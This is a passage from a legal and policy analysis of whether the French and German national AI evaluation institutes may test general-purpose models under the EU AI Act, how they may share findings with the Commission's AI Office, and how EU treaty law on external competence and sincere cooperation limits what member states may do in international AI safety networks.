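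The two arguments apply with different strength to the two agencies. The BSI can use a finding about a dangerous model straight away, for example to help hospitals protect their computers, without taking any action against the developer. The Federal Network Agency has less use for such a finding because it supervises products, not the models they are built on. Its presence in the core may therefore reduce developers' trust in the institute without adding much to the institute's ability to act on what it finds. That would be a reason to separate DE-AISI from the Federal Network Agency first, if the government wants to keep the BSI's expertise readily available.

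The French design only partly avoids this difficulty. ANSSI also has supervisory duties in cybersecurity, and supporting regulation is one of INESIA's missions, so a developer could reasonably ask INESIA, too, where its results might go. But unlike Germany, France has not put its main market surveillance authority for AI inside its evaluation institute.

### Cooperation with each other and with Britain

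The French and German governments agreed on 17 July 2026 to connect their institutes, before DE-AISI had opened. In the conclusions of its meeting in Augustusburg, Saxony, the Franco-German Ministerial Council promised little beyond exchanging knowledge and best practices and contributing to "European efforts in this field". Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* describes a deal signed at the meeting under which the institutes will also cooperate with the two countries' ministries.

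The paragraph in the conclusions sets no deadline, provides no money and does not commit the institutes to testing any model together. It does not mention the Commission or the AI Office. It appears in a chapter on strengthening society, next to a passage on protecting minors online, rather than in the chapter on the European Union. Elsewhere in the conclusions, the two governments call for "a stronger and better coordinated EU external action" and want to review the Commission's role in it, but they do not apply this to AI evaluation.

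Germany's joint statement with the United Kingdom on the safety and security of advanced AI is more specific about the EU because it includes Wildberger's remark about the AI Office's powers. The difference probably reflects the choice of partner more than any German reluctance to involve the AI Office, since France, unlike the United Kingdom, is subject to the same EU law as Germany and doesn't need to be reminded of it.

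### Other member states

France and Germany appear to be the only member states with government institutes for evaluating advanced AI models. France was the only EU member on Bitkom's list of countries that had built such institutes by mid-2026. Apart from Germany's new institute, the list that Wählisch published in September also included only France from the EU. Neither list is complete, since only Bitkom's includes China and only Wählisch's includes India and Kenya. A ministry or university in another member state may also test models without calling itself an institute, much as LNE and Inria did before INESIA existed.

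Several countries have AI regulators that outsiders could mistake for evaluation institutes. Spain created a dedicated agency, AESIA, in 2023 to supervise AI, and it enforces the AI Act. In 2025 Italy made its existing digital and cybersecurity agencies responsible for the Act. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure have prepared to coordinate supervision. All of these bodies may need to test AI products, and some may build up considerable expertise, but their purpose in testing is to enforce the law. This makes them comparable to the Federal Network Agency in its regulatory role, not to INESIA or DE-AISI.

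## Whether a national institute may test a model the Commission supervises

No court appears to have ruled on whether a national institute may test a general-purpose model that the Commission supervises, and no article of the AI Act expressly allows or forbids it. Anyone defending the practice has to build the argument from the Act, the EU treaties and judgments about other products. It runs as follows:

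1. The AI Act reserves the supervision and enforcement of Chapter V to the Commission.
2. Testing that a developer agrees to, and that carries no legal consequence, is neither supervision nor enforcement.
3. National security remains the responsibility of each member state.
4. National institutes may therefore evaluate models with the developer's agreement.

Article 88 assigns supervision and enforcement to the Commission, and the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. The rest is inference, including the claim that a voluntary test falls outside supervision.

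### Testing and supervision

The Act lists evaluations among the Commission's supervisory powers, and Article 92 allows them even without a suspected breach. A national institute that tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is investigating much the same thing the AI Office might. According to DATUREX's *Recital 162*, the legislators centralised these powers to make the best use of expertise at Union level. The Commission could argue that parallel evaluations in 27 capitals would defeat that purpose.

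But giving the Commission a power to evaluate models does not forbid others to do so. Article 92 adds the power to compel providers to cooperate. If only the Commission could evaluate models, universities and private testing companies would break the law whenever they examined one. The Code of Practice would also make little sense, because its signatories send the AI Office reports from outside evaluators. The recital itself refers to supervising and enforcing "the obligations on providers", and an institute that measures a model's capabilities is not enforcing any obligation.

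A broader objection rests on the Act's aim of one set of rules for the whole market. Recital 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rules out national restrictions on developing, marketing and using AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them. Recital 3 says that diverging national rules could fragment the internal market. On a strict reading, national testing would need explicit authorisation, which the Act does not give.

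Both recitals are about AI systems, not the underlying models, and recitals cannot create a prohibition that the articles lack. More importantly, a voluntary test does not restrict the developer. The objection is stronger in practice than in law. If ten national institutes each asked for three weeks with a model before its release, a small developer could hardly agree to all of them, and might find it awkward to accept the German request and refuse the French one.

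### Consent under pressure

The argument depends on the developer being free to refuse a test. Governments buy software, fund research and supervise AI products, so a developer may agree because it fears the consequences of refusing. A European start-up that depends on public money is in a weaker position to refuse than a large American company. The UK institute has reportedly had trouble getting access to models before release, which suggests that at least some developers feel able to refuse.

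Whether a developer was pressured thus depends on the facts of each case. A court would probably ask whether the developer could end the agreement at will, whether anyone had lost a contract or a permit by refusing, and whether the officials asking for access also had power over the developer's products. DE-AISI is more open to challenge on the last point than INESIA because DE-AISI's core includes the Federal Network Agency, which supervises AI products. If a government put developers at a disadvantage for refusing, it would in effect be compelling access to a model, which only the Commission can do under the Act.

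### Published results that work like a sanction

Publishing test results may harm a developer even if it consented to the test or its consent wasn't needed. The closest precedent is a case about vehicle lifts. In January 2001 Tarmo Lehtinen, an official at the Finnish social affairs ministry, said on television that certain lifts made by the Italian company AGM put the people working under them at immediate risk. AGM's sales fell in Finland and elsewhere in Europe, and it sued Lehtinen and the Finnish state, according to Agence Europe's *Finland can be held responsible for damages to a company* (2007).

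The Court of Justice ruled in April 2007 that Finland could be liable even though it had not banned the lifts, because an official's statements can have the same effect as a ban. Neither freedom of speech nor the protection of workers justified the statements. Kokott (2005), the Court's adviser, recounts in *A.G.M.-COS.MET Srl v Suomen valtio and Tarmo Lehtinen* that the Finnish government had argued that Lehtinen was deliberately contradicting his ministry's position. The Court's test was whether viewers could reasonably suppose that he spoke with the authority of his office. An official evaluation institute would find it even harder to present its report as a private opinion.

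The lifts, however, carried the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that its product meets EU safety rules. As Kokott sets out, the directive then in force required member states to treat marked machinery as compliant and not to impede its sale. If a government found a marked machine dangerous, it had to take formal measures and inform the Commission at once. Chapter V of the AI Act has no such marking for models, and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, even following the Code of Practice creates no presumption that a provider complies. An institute that reports a dangerous capability therefore does not contradict an official declaration of safety.

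It is uncertain whether the Court would extend the ruling to AI models. Laurent Vogel of the European Trade Union Institute told Agence Europe at the time that the ruling might discourage governments from warning about real dangers where a formal ban was too cumbersome. His criticism applies especially to evaluation institutes, which cannot ban anything and can only report what they find. The ruling gives them good reason to publish their methods and measurements and let the Commission judge compliance.

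### What national security covers

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not affect the member states' competences over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work, so a metrology laboratory such as LNE can benefit as much as an intelligence service. It also excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. A chat assistant sold to the public is not such a system, and recital 24, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, keeps systems with mixed purposes within the Act. An institute that tests commercial models must therefore rely on the clause about competences.

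The Court of Justice of the European Union has long held that governments cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Its *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020) and in the linked case La Quadrature du Net concerned national laws that made telecoms companies retain or hand over their customers' traffic and location data. It ruled that EU law bars states from requiring this generally and indiscriminately, even to safeguard national security, though it made exceptions for serious threats.

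The legal scholar Vogiatzoglou writes in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the Court confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity, and that EU law applies when a state imposes obligations on companies in a field that EU law touches. She says Article 2(3) of the AI Act arguably conflicts with this case law because it does not distinguish between public and private actors. The case law would prevail over the Act, in her view, because it is part of the EU's primary law. No case on the Act's exception had reached the Court when she wrote in December 2024.

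A recent telecoms case points the same way. In 2022 Elisa Eesti, an Estonian network operator, applied for permission to use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and the government granted it only for a limited time because it considered Huawei a high-risk supplier. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), that member states may exclude equipment whose manufacturer poses a risk to national security, but that such measures must be proportionate under EU law. According to MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism*, she relied on the Court's recent Protectus judgment for the point that a security purpose does not by itself take a national measure outside EU law. The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not ruled as of April 2026, according to Just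 Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*.

These cases limit the argument from national security, but voluntary testing does not depend heavily on it. Even if EU law applies in full, a challenger must still identify a rule that the test breaks. The telecoms companies had to hand over data and Elisa Eesti had to remove equipment, whereas a developer takes part in a voluntary test by choice. A government would mainly need the national security argument if a court found that a test or a report restricted trade. It could then argue that the restriction was a proportionate way to protect the state.

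That justification would not cover every subject an institute might want to study. Vogiatzoglou explains that the Court connects national security with protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, above all against activities that could seriously destabilise a country. Testing whether a model can help attackers shut down the power grid fits this description, but testing whether it gives worse career advice to women does not. Bitkom's narrow remit for DE-AISI would therefore be easier to defend legally than the broader one favoured by the DFKI researchers, at least where the institute needs to rely on national security.

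### Three invented cases

The following hypothetical cases are ordered from the least intrusive action a government might take to one that is probably not allowed.

#### A released model and a public report

DE-AISI buys ordinary access to a French developer's model, which anyone in the EU can use. It has the model attempt 40 simulated attacks on a water utility's network. The model completes 12, and the institute publishes the tasks, the settings and the result.

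This is almost certainly lawful. The institute used no public power to obtain access and did not order the developer to do anything. The developer's terms of use might forbid such tests, but breaching those terms would be a contractual matter and would not encroach on the Commission's powers. The report also does not become a sanction merely because some customers read it and go elsewhere.

The answer changes if the institute adds that the model violates the AI Act and that German companies should stop using it. The Commission decides whether a provider complies with Chapter V, subject to court review. The advice to stop using the model closely resembles Lehtinen's warning, and the developer could ask a court to hold Germany liable for lost sales. The institute could safely tell water utilities which weaknesses the model had exploited, so that the utilities could repair them. That advice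 concerns the utilities' defences and leaves them free to keep using the model.

#### An unreleased model and a serious danger

An American developer gives INESIA access to an unreleased model under a contract. The French testers find that it can write working attacks on the control software of European power grids.

The legal case for the testing itself is strong. Article 2(8) excludes testing from the Act if it takes place before a model is placed on the market and the testers respect other EU law. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the same explanation for research and development before release. Since "placing on the market" means making a model available in the Union for the first time, the exclusion should apply even if the developer already sells the model in the United States. But the legislators wrote it mainly to protect research and innovation, so its application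 to government testers is inferred from the wording. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so an institute might lose its protection if it ran an AI agent on the live internet, as the UK institute did in July 2026.

The Commission may already be involved before the model is released. Providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office may therefore be discussing the risks with the developer while INESIA tests the model. Neither needs the other's permission, and the danger INESIA found does not make its test unlawful. INESIA can tell the developer, which may fix the model or postpone the release. Whether INESIA may also inform the Commission or other institutes depends on the contract and confidentiality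 rules.

The contract could still raise legal problems if it went beyond testing, for example if the developer promised not to release the model anywhere in the EU until INESIA approved it. INESIA would then be deciding when a product could enter the market, much like a licensing authority. The developer's agreement probably would not make this lawful, because a private company cannot give a national body a power that the Act reserves to the Commission.

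#### A request to delay the release

After reading INESIA's findings, a French ministry asks the developer, without making any threat, to hold the model back in France for three months. The ministry does not object to its release in the other 26 member states.

The test remains lawful, but the request probably isn't, unless France can justify it. The Commission also begins with a request, under Article 93, when it wants a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The ministry is asking for the same thing without that power. In the vehicle lifts case the Court looked at the effect of an official's words, and few developers would ignore a letter like this from the government of a large market. This weakens the reply France could make, that a letter with no fine behind it is not enforcement. A delay in France alone would also divide the internal market, which the Act is meant to prevent.

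A national institute may therefore find out what a model can do, but may not influence whether, when or on what terms people in the EU can obtain it. No article of the Act states this distinction explicitly. It follows from the Commission's exclusive powers and the ruling on the lifts, and a court might draw the line somewhat differently.

France's best defence is national security. France could explain that grid operators need three months to repair the software that the model can attack. If the judges follow Ćapeta, they would apply EU law and ask whether the delay was proportionate. A delay tied to a specific repair would then have a better chance than an open-ended one. But Estonia could point to a permit scheme that derives from EU telecoms law, as Covington's *CJEU Advocate General Indicates That Communications Network Operators Can Lawfully Be Required* (2026) explains, while the AI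 Act provides no national permit scheme for models.

France would be safer taking its findings to the Commission. The Commission can order interim measures, but only after an initial finding of infringement, and a developer may comply fully with the Act and still have a model that endangers the French grid. If the danger were confined to France, it might not count as a systemic risk at Union level either. The ministry's request would then be hardest to condemn, because the Commission might have no clear power to act instead of the ministry.

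### A national institute as the Commission's expert

The Commission could involve a national institute in supervision by appointing it as an independent expert to evaluate a model under Article 92. Such an evaluation serves the Commission's purposes and relies on the Commission's power to compel access, whoever runs the tests.

The rules seem to allow the Commission to appoint an organisation as an expert. They require the Commission to look at an expert's ownership, governance, management, personnel and information security arrangements, which would make little sense if only individuals could qualify. Since INESIA is not a legal entity, one of its members, such as Inria, would presumably have to apply instead.

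An institute's staff could also assist the Commission through the scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* requires panel members to serve in a personal capacity for two years and bars them from delegating their work. A researcher from Inria could therefore sit on the panel and carry out an evaluation, but not as a representative of INESIA or France. The panel can include no more than three nationals of any member state, which would limit the Commission's access to French or German expertise.

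Panel members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. It is unclear whether a testing agreement signed by a researcher's employer counts as the researcher's own contract. The researcher would probably have to disclose the agreement either way, since the declaration of interests covers anything that others could reasonably see as compromising.

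An institute would have to explain its testing agreements with developers. The European Commission must also consider whether an expert has already evaluated models on the Commission's behalf, so regular appointments could raise doubts about an institute's independence. The Commission can end an appointment if a material change calls the expert's independence into serious doubt, for example if the institute signs an agreement with another developer halfway through. The Commission weighs these factors, and none of them automatically excludes an institute. An unpaid agreement that leaves an institute free to publish should count against it less than a lucrative consultancy contract.

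The institute would also owe the Commission confidentiality. If INESIA's testers learned during a Commission evaluation that a model could disable French hospitals, this duty might prevent them from warning the SGDSN, the security secretariat that helps lead the institute.

Developers might become more guarded as well. A company that voluntarily showed a model to the institute's testers could later face the same people when refusing them access could lead to a fine. It would then have reason to show them less the next time they asked for voluntary access. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* raised a similar concern in 2024 about the AI Office, which has to win developers' trust while enforcing the law against them. The risk is greater for DE-AISI than for INESIA because the German government has promised that DE-AISI will be non-regulatory,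 whereas supporting regulation is one of INESIA's stated missions.

The Commission could avoid much of this by using an institute's methods. INESIA could publish a set of grid-attack tasks and scoring software, and the AI Office could run them on a model it had compelled access to. INESIA would then never see the confidential results, and developers could keep treating it as a scientific partner. But running such tests well takes experienced people, and the Commission would still have to find them elsewhere.

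## What national institutes and the Commission may tell each other

The AI Act has no rule specifically for exchanges between a national evaluation institute and the AI Office. If INESIA or DE-AISI wants to report a dangerous finding to the Commission, or learn what the Commission has found, it must rely on provisions written for regulators and keep any promises it has made to the developer.

### A German finding that reaches Brussels

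Pralle and colleagues report no case in which information shared with DE-AISI led the Federal Network Agency to request enforcement, but an example shows how this could happen.

Suppose that in 2028 an American developer shows DE-AISI internal results in which its model makes far more mistakes in German than in English. The Federal Network Agency is investigating a German company's recruitment tool that runs on the same model.

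The developer may show DE-AISI its results, and the agreement between them determines what the institute may do with the results. The law is unclear on whether DE-AISI may tell the agency about them. Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, covers authorities and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation". The German government describes DE-AISI as non-regulatory, so the rule probably doesn't cover it. In that case, the developer has to rely on the agreement and on German law to keep its results confidential.

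As long as DE-AISI is a virtual institute, the person who receives the results there may also work for the agency, so the agency could learn the results without anyone forwarding them. An agreement that only forbids DE-AISI to disclose results to third parties might not prevent this. An agreement that names the people who may see the results would protect the developer better.

The agency's request to the Commission would probably be lawful under Article 88(2), since it would serve the agency's own investigation of the recruitment tool. If DE-AISI had instead learned that the model could help someone design a pathogen, the agency could hardly claim that it needed the Commission's help to supervise a product. It could still write informally to the AI Office, because the Act does not limit where the Office may get its information.

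The Commission may then act but does not have to. A brief hint from Berlin could be enough to start an inquiry, because the Commission can ask the developer directly for documentation on how the model performs in German and would not need the developer's confidential results. The developer might complain in court that the Commission had exploited information given for scientific purposes, and the Commission could reply that its evidence came from its own request. It is uncertain who would win.

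Pralle and colleagues propose sharing only general findings, and their proposal covers both the agency and the BSI. DE-AISI could say that some leading models perform worse in German, without saying which. The agency would lose little, because it could test the recruitment tool in German itself. Likewise, the BSI could warn hospitals about a software flaw that models have learned to exploit, without naming a model.

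The proposal works less well if only one model has the dangerous ability, since specialists could guess which one. It would also be of limited use to the AI Office, which acts against individual providers and could at most ask them all the same question. Pralle and colleagues do not say whether the limit should apply to DE-AISI's direct contacts with the AI Office.

### Whether an institute has to report

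Article 64 of the Act requires member states to "facilitate the tasks entrusted to the AI Office". INESIA and DE-AISI belong to member states, so the Commission could argue that they must tell it about a dangerous model, and that failing to do so would breach the duty of sincere cooperation.

But the legislators spelled out reporting duties where they wanted them. The Act as amended in July, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires national competent authorities to notify the Commission immediately of serious incidents involving AI systems. Market surveillance authorities must also inform the Commission when a product breaks the rules beyond their own borders. The Act sets no similar duty for bodies that evaluate models. A court would probably not read one general sentence in Article 64 as an obligation to hand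 over confidential test results, though it might be stricter if a government had concealed an immediate threat to other member states.

An institute can also report a danger through the AI Board, which may invite other national bodies to its meetings case by case. The Board receives member states' opinions on the scientific panel's alerts about models. INESIA could explain at such a meeting why it considers an alert justified, but an invitation would not release it from a promise of confidentiality.

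### External reports under the Code of Practice

Test results can also reach the AI Office through the developer. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. Appendix 3.5 exempts a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions. It also exempts a developer that searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator, and gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

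Under Measure 7.4, the developer gives the AI Office a Model Report, including any available external reports, by the time it releases the model. The European Commission writes in its July 2026 action plan that these reports will support the AI Office's regulatory activities. An evaluator with no enforcement powers can therefore produce evidence for the regulator.

A government institute's report can count as an independent external evaluation, because the Code's definition of an independent external evaluator does not exclude public bodies. The definition covers any natural or legal person that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and whose conclusions the developer does not control. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reports that the first draft suggested the AI Office as a tester. The final text on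 external evaluations names no particular body.

The institutes might still have trouble meeting the conditions:

- INESIA and, for now, DE-AISI have no legal personality, so one of their member bodies or the state would presumably have to be the evaluator.
- If a developer were a major customer of LNE, LNE might no longer be financially independent of it.
- Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and experience of testing models. DE-AISI has no track record of its own yet, though its staff may have relevant experience.

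The Commission plans to propose criteria for external evaluators, which could settle some of these points.

A report also has to come from an evaluation under Appendix 3.5. If DE-AISI bought ordinary access to a released model and published its findings, Measure 7.4 would not require the developer to attach them. The findings could still matter, because signatories must update a Model Report when new developments show that their risk assessment is materially inaccurate. When identifying risks, signatories must also consider information from initiatives endorsed by the AI Office, and the Code gives the Network as an example. Developers could therefore have to consider a French finding published through the Network, but only with the AI Office's endorsement.

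The developer and the institute might agree to keep a report confidential. Under Measure 7.4, existing confidentiality obligations still apply and evaluators control the publication of their findings, so the developer could probably leave the report out. But signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The Commission can also demand further information under Article 91. A private agreement is therefore more likely to delay the Commission's access to the results than to prevent it.

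This makes the German example less worrying for a developer that has signed the Code and chosen DE-AISI as its external evaluator. The AI Office will normally receive the report anyway, and the developer will know what is in it. The worry is more justified when a developer shows DE-AISI an early version months before release, or a model it never sells in the EU. The regulator could then learn from a leak something the developer did not yet have to report.

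### What the Commission may pass on

Suppose the AI Office compels access to a model and discovers that the model can shut down a hospital's network. INESIA then asks for the details so that French experts can reproduce the attack and develop a defence.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to keep confidential the information it obtains in its work under the Act, particularly to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. The article does not prohibit all sharing, and it refers to confidential exchanges between the Commission and "national competent authorities". The Act defines these as market surveillance authorities and the authorities that oversee certification bodies, so the term does not cover INESIA or DE-AISI.

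Other articles name further recipients, as the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke shows:

| Recipient | What it may receive |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Information about a model that it needs to finish investigating a high-risk product |
| Competent authorities of the member states | Information from the AI Office's monitoring of the products it supervises |
| Bodies protecting fundamental rights | Documentation on high-risk products, from a market surveillance authority |
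| Expert appointed by the Commission | Access to the model for the evaluation |
| National evaluation institute | Nothing specified |

EU legislators gave bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents collected under the AI Act, even though those bodies enforce other laws, such as those against discrimination. The legislators did not do the same for evaluation institutes when they amended the Act in July 2026, although by then INESIA had existed for over a year and Germany had decided to create DE-AISI. This omission does not ban sharing the information with the institutes, but it makes it hard to argue that they have a right to it.

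INESIA's best argument for receiving the results rests on Article 78(4), under which the confidentiality rules do not affect the rights and obligations of the Commission, the member states and "their relevant authorities" to exchange information and issue warnings. The French government could say that INESIA is a relevant authority for the security of advanced AI. But the paragraph only preserves rights that exist elsewhere, so France would still have to find a rule that entitles INESIA to the results.

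The Commission is therefore probably not allowed to give INESIA the full file just because the institute would find it useful. It could warn France that certain models can exploit a particular flaw in hospital software, provided the warning reveals no trade secrets. It could also ask the developer for permission to share more. Appointing one of INESIA's members as an expert would not help INESIA much, because that member would have a duty of confidentiality to the Commission.

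The AI Board, which the AI Office consults before an evaluation, only partly solves the problem. The Act does not entitle Board members to the detailed results, and Article 78 also applies to any confidential information they do receive.

Germany's staffing problem also arises when information passes from the Commission to the national institute. The Federal Network Agency may receive confidential information about a model for its investigation of the recruitment tool. If the employee who reads it also works for DE-AISI, the institute could learn something that the Commission had no clear right to tell it. Keeping separate files would not solve this if the same person works with both.

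### Developers' trust and the regulator's knowledge

Little evidence supports the argument that developers will show more to an institute kept separate from regulators. Pralle and colleagues do not measure whether developers withhold information, and the UK institute, which is not a regulator, has had mixed success in getting access.

Bitkom itself attributes the British access largely to the UK institute's excellent research, arguing that developers open their models because they benefit from the institute's expertise. Bitkom also opposes any regulatory mandate for DE-AISI, so it evidently considers separation from regulation important, but the British example cannot show how much each factor contributed.

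Some indirect evidence suggests that developers dislike outside testing when it has legal consequences. While experts were drafting the Code, the think tank interface wrote that mandatory external assessment before release was arguably the Code's most contentious measure, and reported growing opposition from industry. Some of that opposition may have been about cost, delay or the security of the models.

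The argument against separation is that it could leave the AI Office unaware of a danger that another public body has already found. Strict separation does create this risk, but how often it would matter is unknown. No public case appears to exist in which INESIA or DE-AISI knew of a serious danger and the AI Office did not, but both institutes are young and such a case would probably stay secret.

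The AI Office also receives Model Reports and incident reports from signatories of the Code. Signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Incident reports arrive after the harm has occurred, whereas an institute testing an unreleased model might discover the danger months earlier.

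Strict separation therefore does the most harm when an institute finds a severe danger in an unreleased model, but these are also the models for which it most needs the developer's trust. For ordinary results, such as a model's weaker performance in German, the AI Office can wait for the Model Report or ask the developer itself. Bitkom wants DE-AISI to coordinate closely with the AI Office, so it is not demanding complete separation, but it does not say whether this coordination should include results about individual developers.

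As a reasonable compromise, an institute could keep ordinary results confidential but reserve the right to inform the AI Office of a severe danger that the developer has failed to address by an agreed deadline. The testing agreement would have to include this right and define what counts as severe. Some developers might refuse to sign, but those that signed would know before handing over a model when the institute could inform the regulator.

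## Who may represent Europe under EU law

The EU treaties determine whether French officials may present INESIA's finding that a model is dangerous as Europe's view abroad. A testing agreement cannot settle that, though it can settle whether INESIA may tell other evaluators about the model. The treaties also limit the agreements that member states may make and how they may act in their own name. The Court of Justice developed most of the rules in disputes about lorry drivers, ships and chemicals, and it does not appear to have ruled on a body like the Network.

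### Speaking for the Union and deciding what it says

Article 17(1) of the Treaty on European Union makes the Commission responsible for representing the Union abroad, except in the common foreign and security policy and some other cases under the treaties. The Network deals with the science of testing commercial models, so the Commission's AI Office speaks for the Union there. A French official could tell the other members that France considered a model too dangerous, but would be taking over the Commission's role by saying that the EU did.

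The Commission does not decide the Union's view alone, because Article 16 gives policy-making to the Council of the European Union (the Council), where ministers from the member states meet. In *Council v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice applied this division of powers even to a text that was not legally binding.

Switzerland had agreed to contribute money to newer member states in exchange for access to the EU's internal market. In December 2012 the Council asked the Commission to discuss a similar contribution for Croatia. In the talks, Switzerland promised 45 million francs over five years, in a text that was not legally binding. The Council and the member states objected when the Commission decided to sign the text without their approval, but two commissioners signed it in November 2013.

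The Commission argued that signing was merely an act of representation, because the Council had already fixed the Union's position when it opened the talks. France and Germany were among the governments that supported the Council. The Court annulled the Commission's decision, reasoning that someone has to check whether the final text still serves the Union's interests, and that this is a policy choice for the Council. A negotiating mandate cannot replace that check, because nobody knows the outcome of negotiations when they begin. To avoid harming relations with Switzerland, the Court kept the decision's effects in place until a new one replaced it.

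Lawyers for the Council of the European Union (2016) concluded that the judgment had clarified how the Union negotiates and signs non-binding texts. The Seoul statement of May 2024 is also a non-binding text agreed with countries outside the EU, so the Commission may well have needed the Council's approval to join it on the Union's behalf. But the argument is weaker than in the Swiss case because the Seoul signatories did not promise money or any particular action.

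### Agreements that only the Union may make

The Union's exclusive external competence goes back to a dispute about the working hours of lorry drivers. In 1962 five of the six countries then in the European Community, the Union's predecessor, signed the European Road Transport Agreement (ERTA), but too few countries ratified it. Negotiations on a new version began in 1967. In 1969 the Community adopted its own regulation on driving and rest periods, and in March 1970 the six governments agreed in the Council on how they would conclude the negotiations themselves. The Commission sued, arguing that only the Community could now conclude them.

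The Court of Justice (1971) accepted that once the Community has adopted common rules, its member states may no longer, individually or together, make commitments to other countries that affect those rules or alter their scope. The Commission nevertheless lost the case, because the negotiations had started before the regulation existed and the governments had acted jointly in the Community's interest.

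Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union now contains the principle. It gives the Union exclusive competence to conclude an international agreement if, among other grounds, the agreement may affect common EU rules. So although the Union and its member states share competence over the internal market, each EU law on AI widens the range of agreements that France and Germany can no longer make on their own.

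The Court of Justice later applied the principle to a proposal that fell far short of an agreement. Greece had asked a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, to consider checklists that would help countries monitor whether ships and ports complied with international security rules. The EU had already incorporated those rules into a regulation. In *Commission of the European Communities v Hellenic Republic* (2009), usually called Commission v Greece, the Court found that Greece had breached its treaty obligations by submitting the proposal.

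*Extending the Reach of the AETR Principle* (2009), a comment on the judgment that uses the French abbreviation for ERTA, explains that the case was new because Greece had only started a process that might lead to new international rules, and those rules would not have bound the Community directly. The Community was not a member of the IMO, but its member states were, and they could exercise the Community's competence there by acting jointly in its interest.

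### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The member states had no seats of their own in a recent treaty on AI. In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU but includes all 27 member states, adopted a convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Commission signed it for the Union in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (2024), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, names Commission vice-president Věra Jourová as the Union's representative at the ceremony.

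The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) explains why the Union signed the convention without its member states. The convention and the AI Act largely overlap in whom they cover, what they cover and what they require. Concluding the convention might therefore affect common EU rules, so the Union had exclusive external competence and only the Union should become a party. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 20 signatory countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States, but none of the EU's 27 member states.

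Not all the governments agreed with this reasoning. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024), 24 voted for the decision and three abstained. Portugal declared that the convention concerned shared competences, particularly in matters that the AI Act excludes.

In its own statement, France did not dispute the Union's exclusive competence, but it wanted to be sure that Europe would have enough influence. The Union is seeking 27 votes in the body that will oversee the convention, one for each member state. If it cannot get them, the Council, in its decision, calls on the Commission to propose that member states join alongside the Union. France insisted on this, while the Commission promised only to consider other appropriate courses of action.

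The Commission also objected to being told to sign. It cited an April 2024 judgment which, in its view, gave it the exclusive right to sign international agreements outside foreign and security policy. Together with the Swiss case, this suggests a fairly clear division of labour, in which the Council decides whether the Union joins a text and the Commission signs it.

In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the convention, the Council of the European Union did not claim exclusive competence over all international work on AI. It repeated that the division of competences for any other agreement depends on that agreement's specific features. It also wanted the Union and its member states to keep their "direct and active role" in expressing the Union's voice. France can cite this passage to defend its seat in the Network, although the Council added that the Union and its member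 states should act in a consistent and coordinated way.

### Sincere cooperation where competence is shared

Member states owe the Union a duty of sincere cooperation even where they may still make their own agreements. The Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission v Sweden* (2010) shows how demanding this duty can be.

The Union and all its member states are parties to the Stockholm Convention, which restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. On 14 July 2005 Sweden proposed on its own adding PFOS, an industrial chemical, to the convention. The Commission and the other governments had been working on a different timetable, though they did not dispute that PFOS was dangerous.

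In March 2005 the Council had recommended proposing up to three more chemicals, chosen first from those already controlled under a narrower treaty, the Aarhus Protocol, which did not then cover PFOS. Eight days before Sweden's proposal, a Council working party agreed to put PFOS forward under the Aarhus Protocol once the Commission had proposed EU controls on it. The working party also discussed the cost of acting under the Stockholm Convention, because developing countries might ask for more financial aid if the convention's list of chemicals grew.

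Sweden replied that it had consulted the other member states and tried to obtain a joint proposal, and that there was no common position on PFOS. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom supported Sweden. The British government warned that a ruling against Sweden would in effect give the Community exclusive competence that the treaties had not given it.

The Court assumed that competence was shared and still ruled against Sweden. It found that there was a common strategy not to propose PFOS under the Stockholm Convention for the time being. Such a strategy can take any form, as long as its content can be proved. Sweden's proposal could also have led to a rule binding the Union, which did not have enough votes to block it. Since the convention did not allow the Union and its member states to both vote on the same matter, either Sweden or the Union would have had to give up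 its vote. The Court concluded that acting separately was likely to weaken Europe's negotiating power.

Sweden and Greece each broke EU law by making a proposal in an international body, not by belonging to it.

### What binds France and the Commission in the Network

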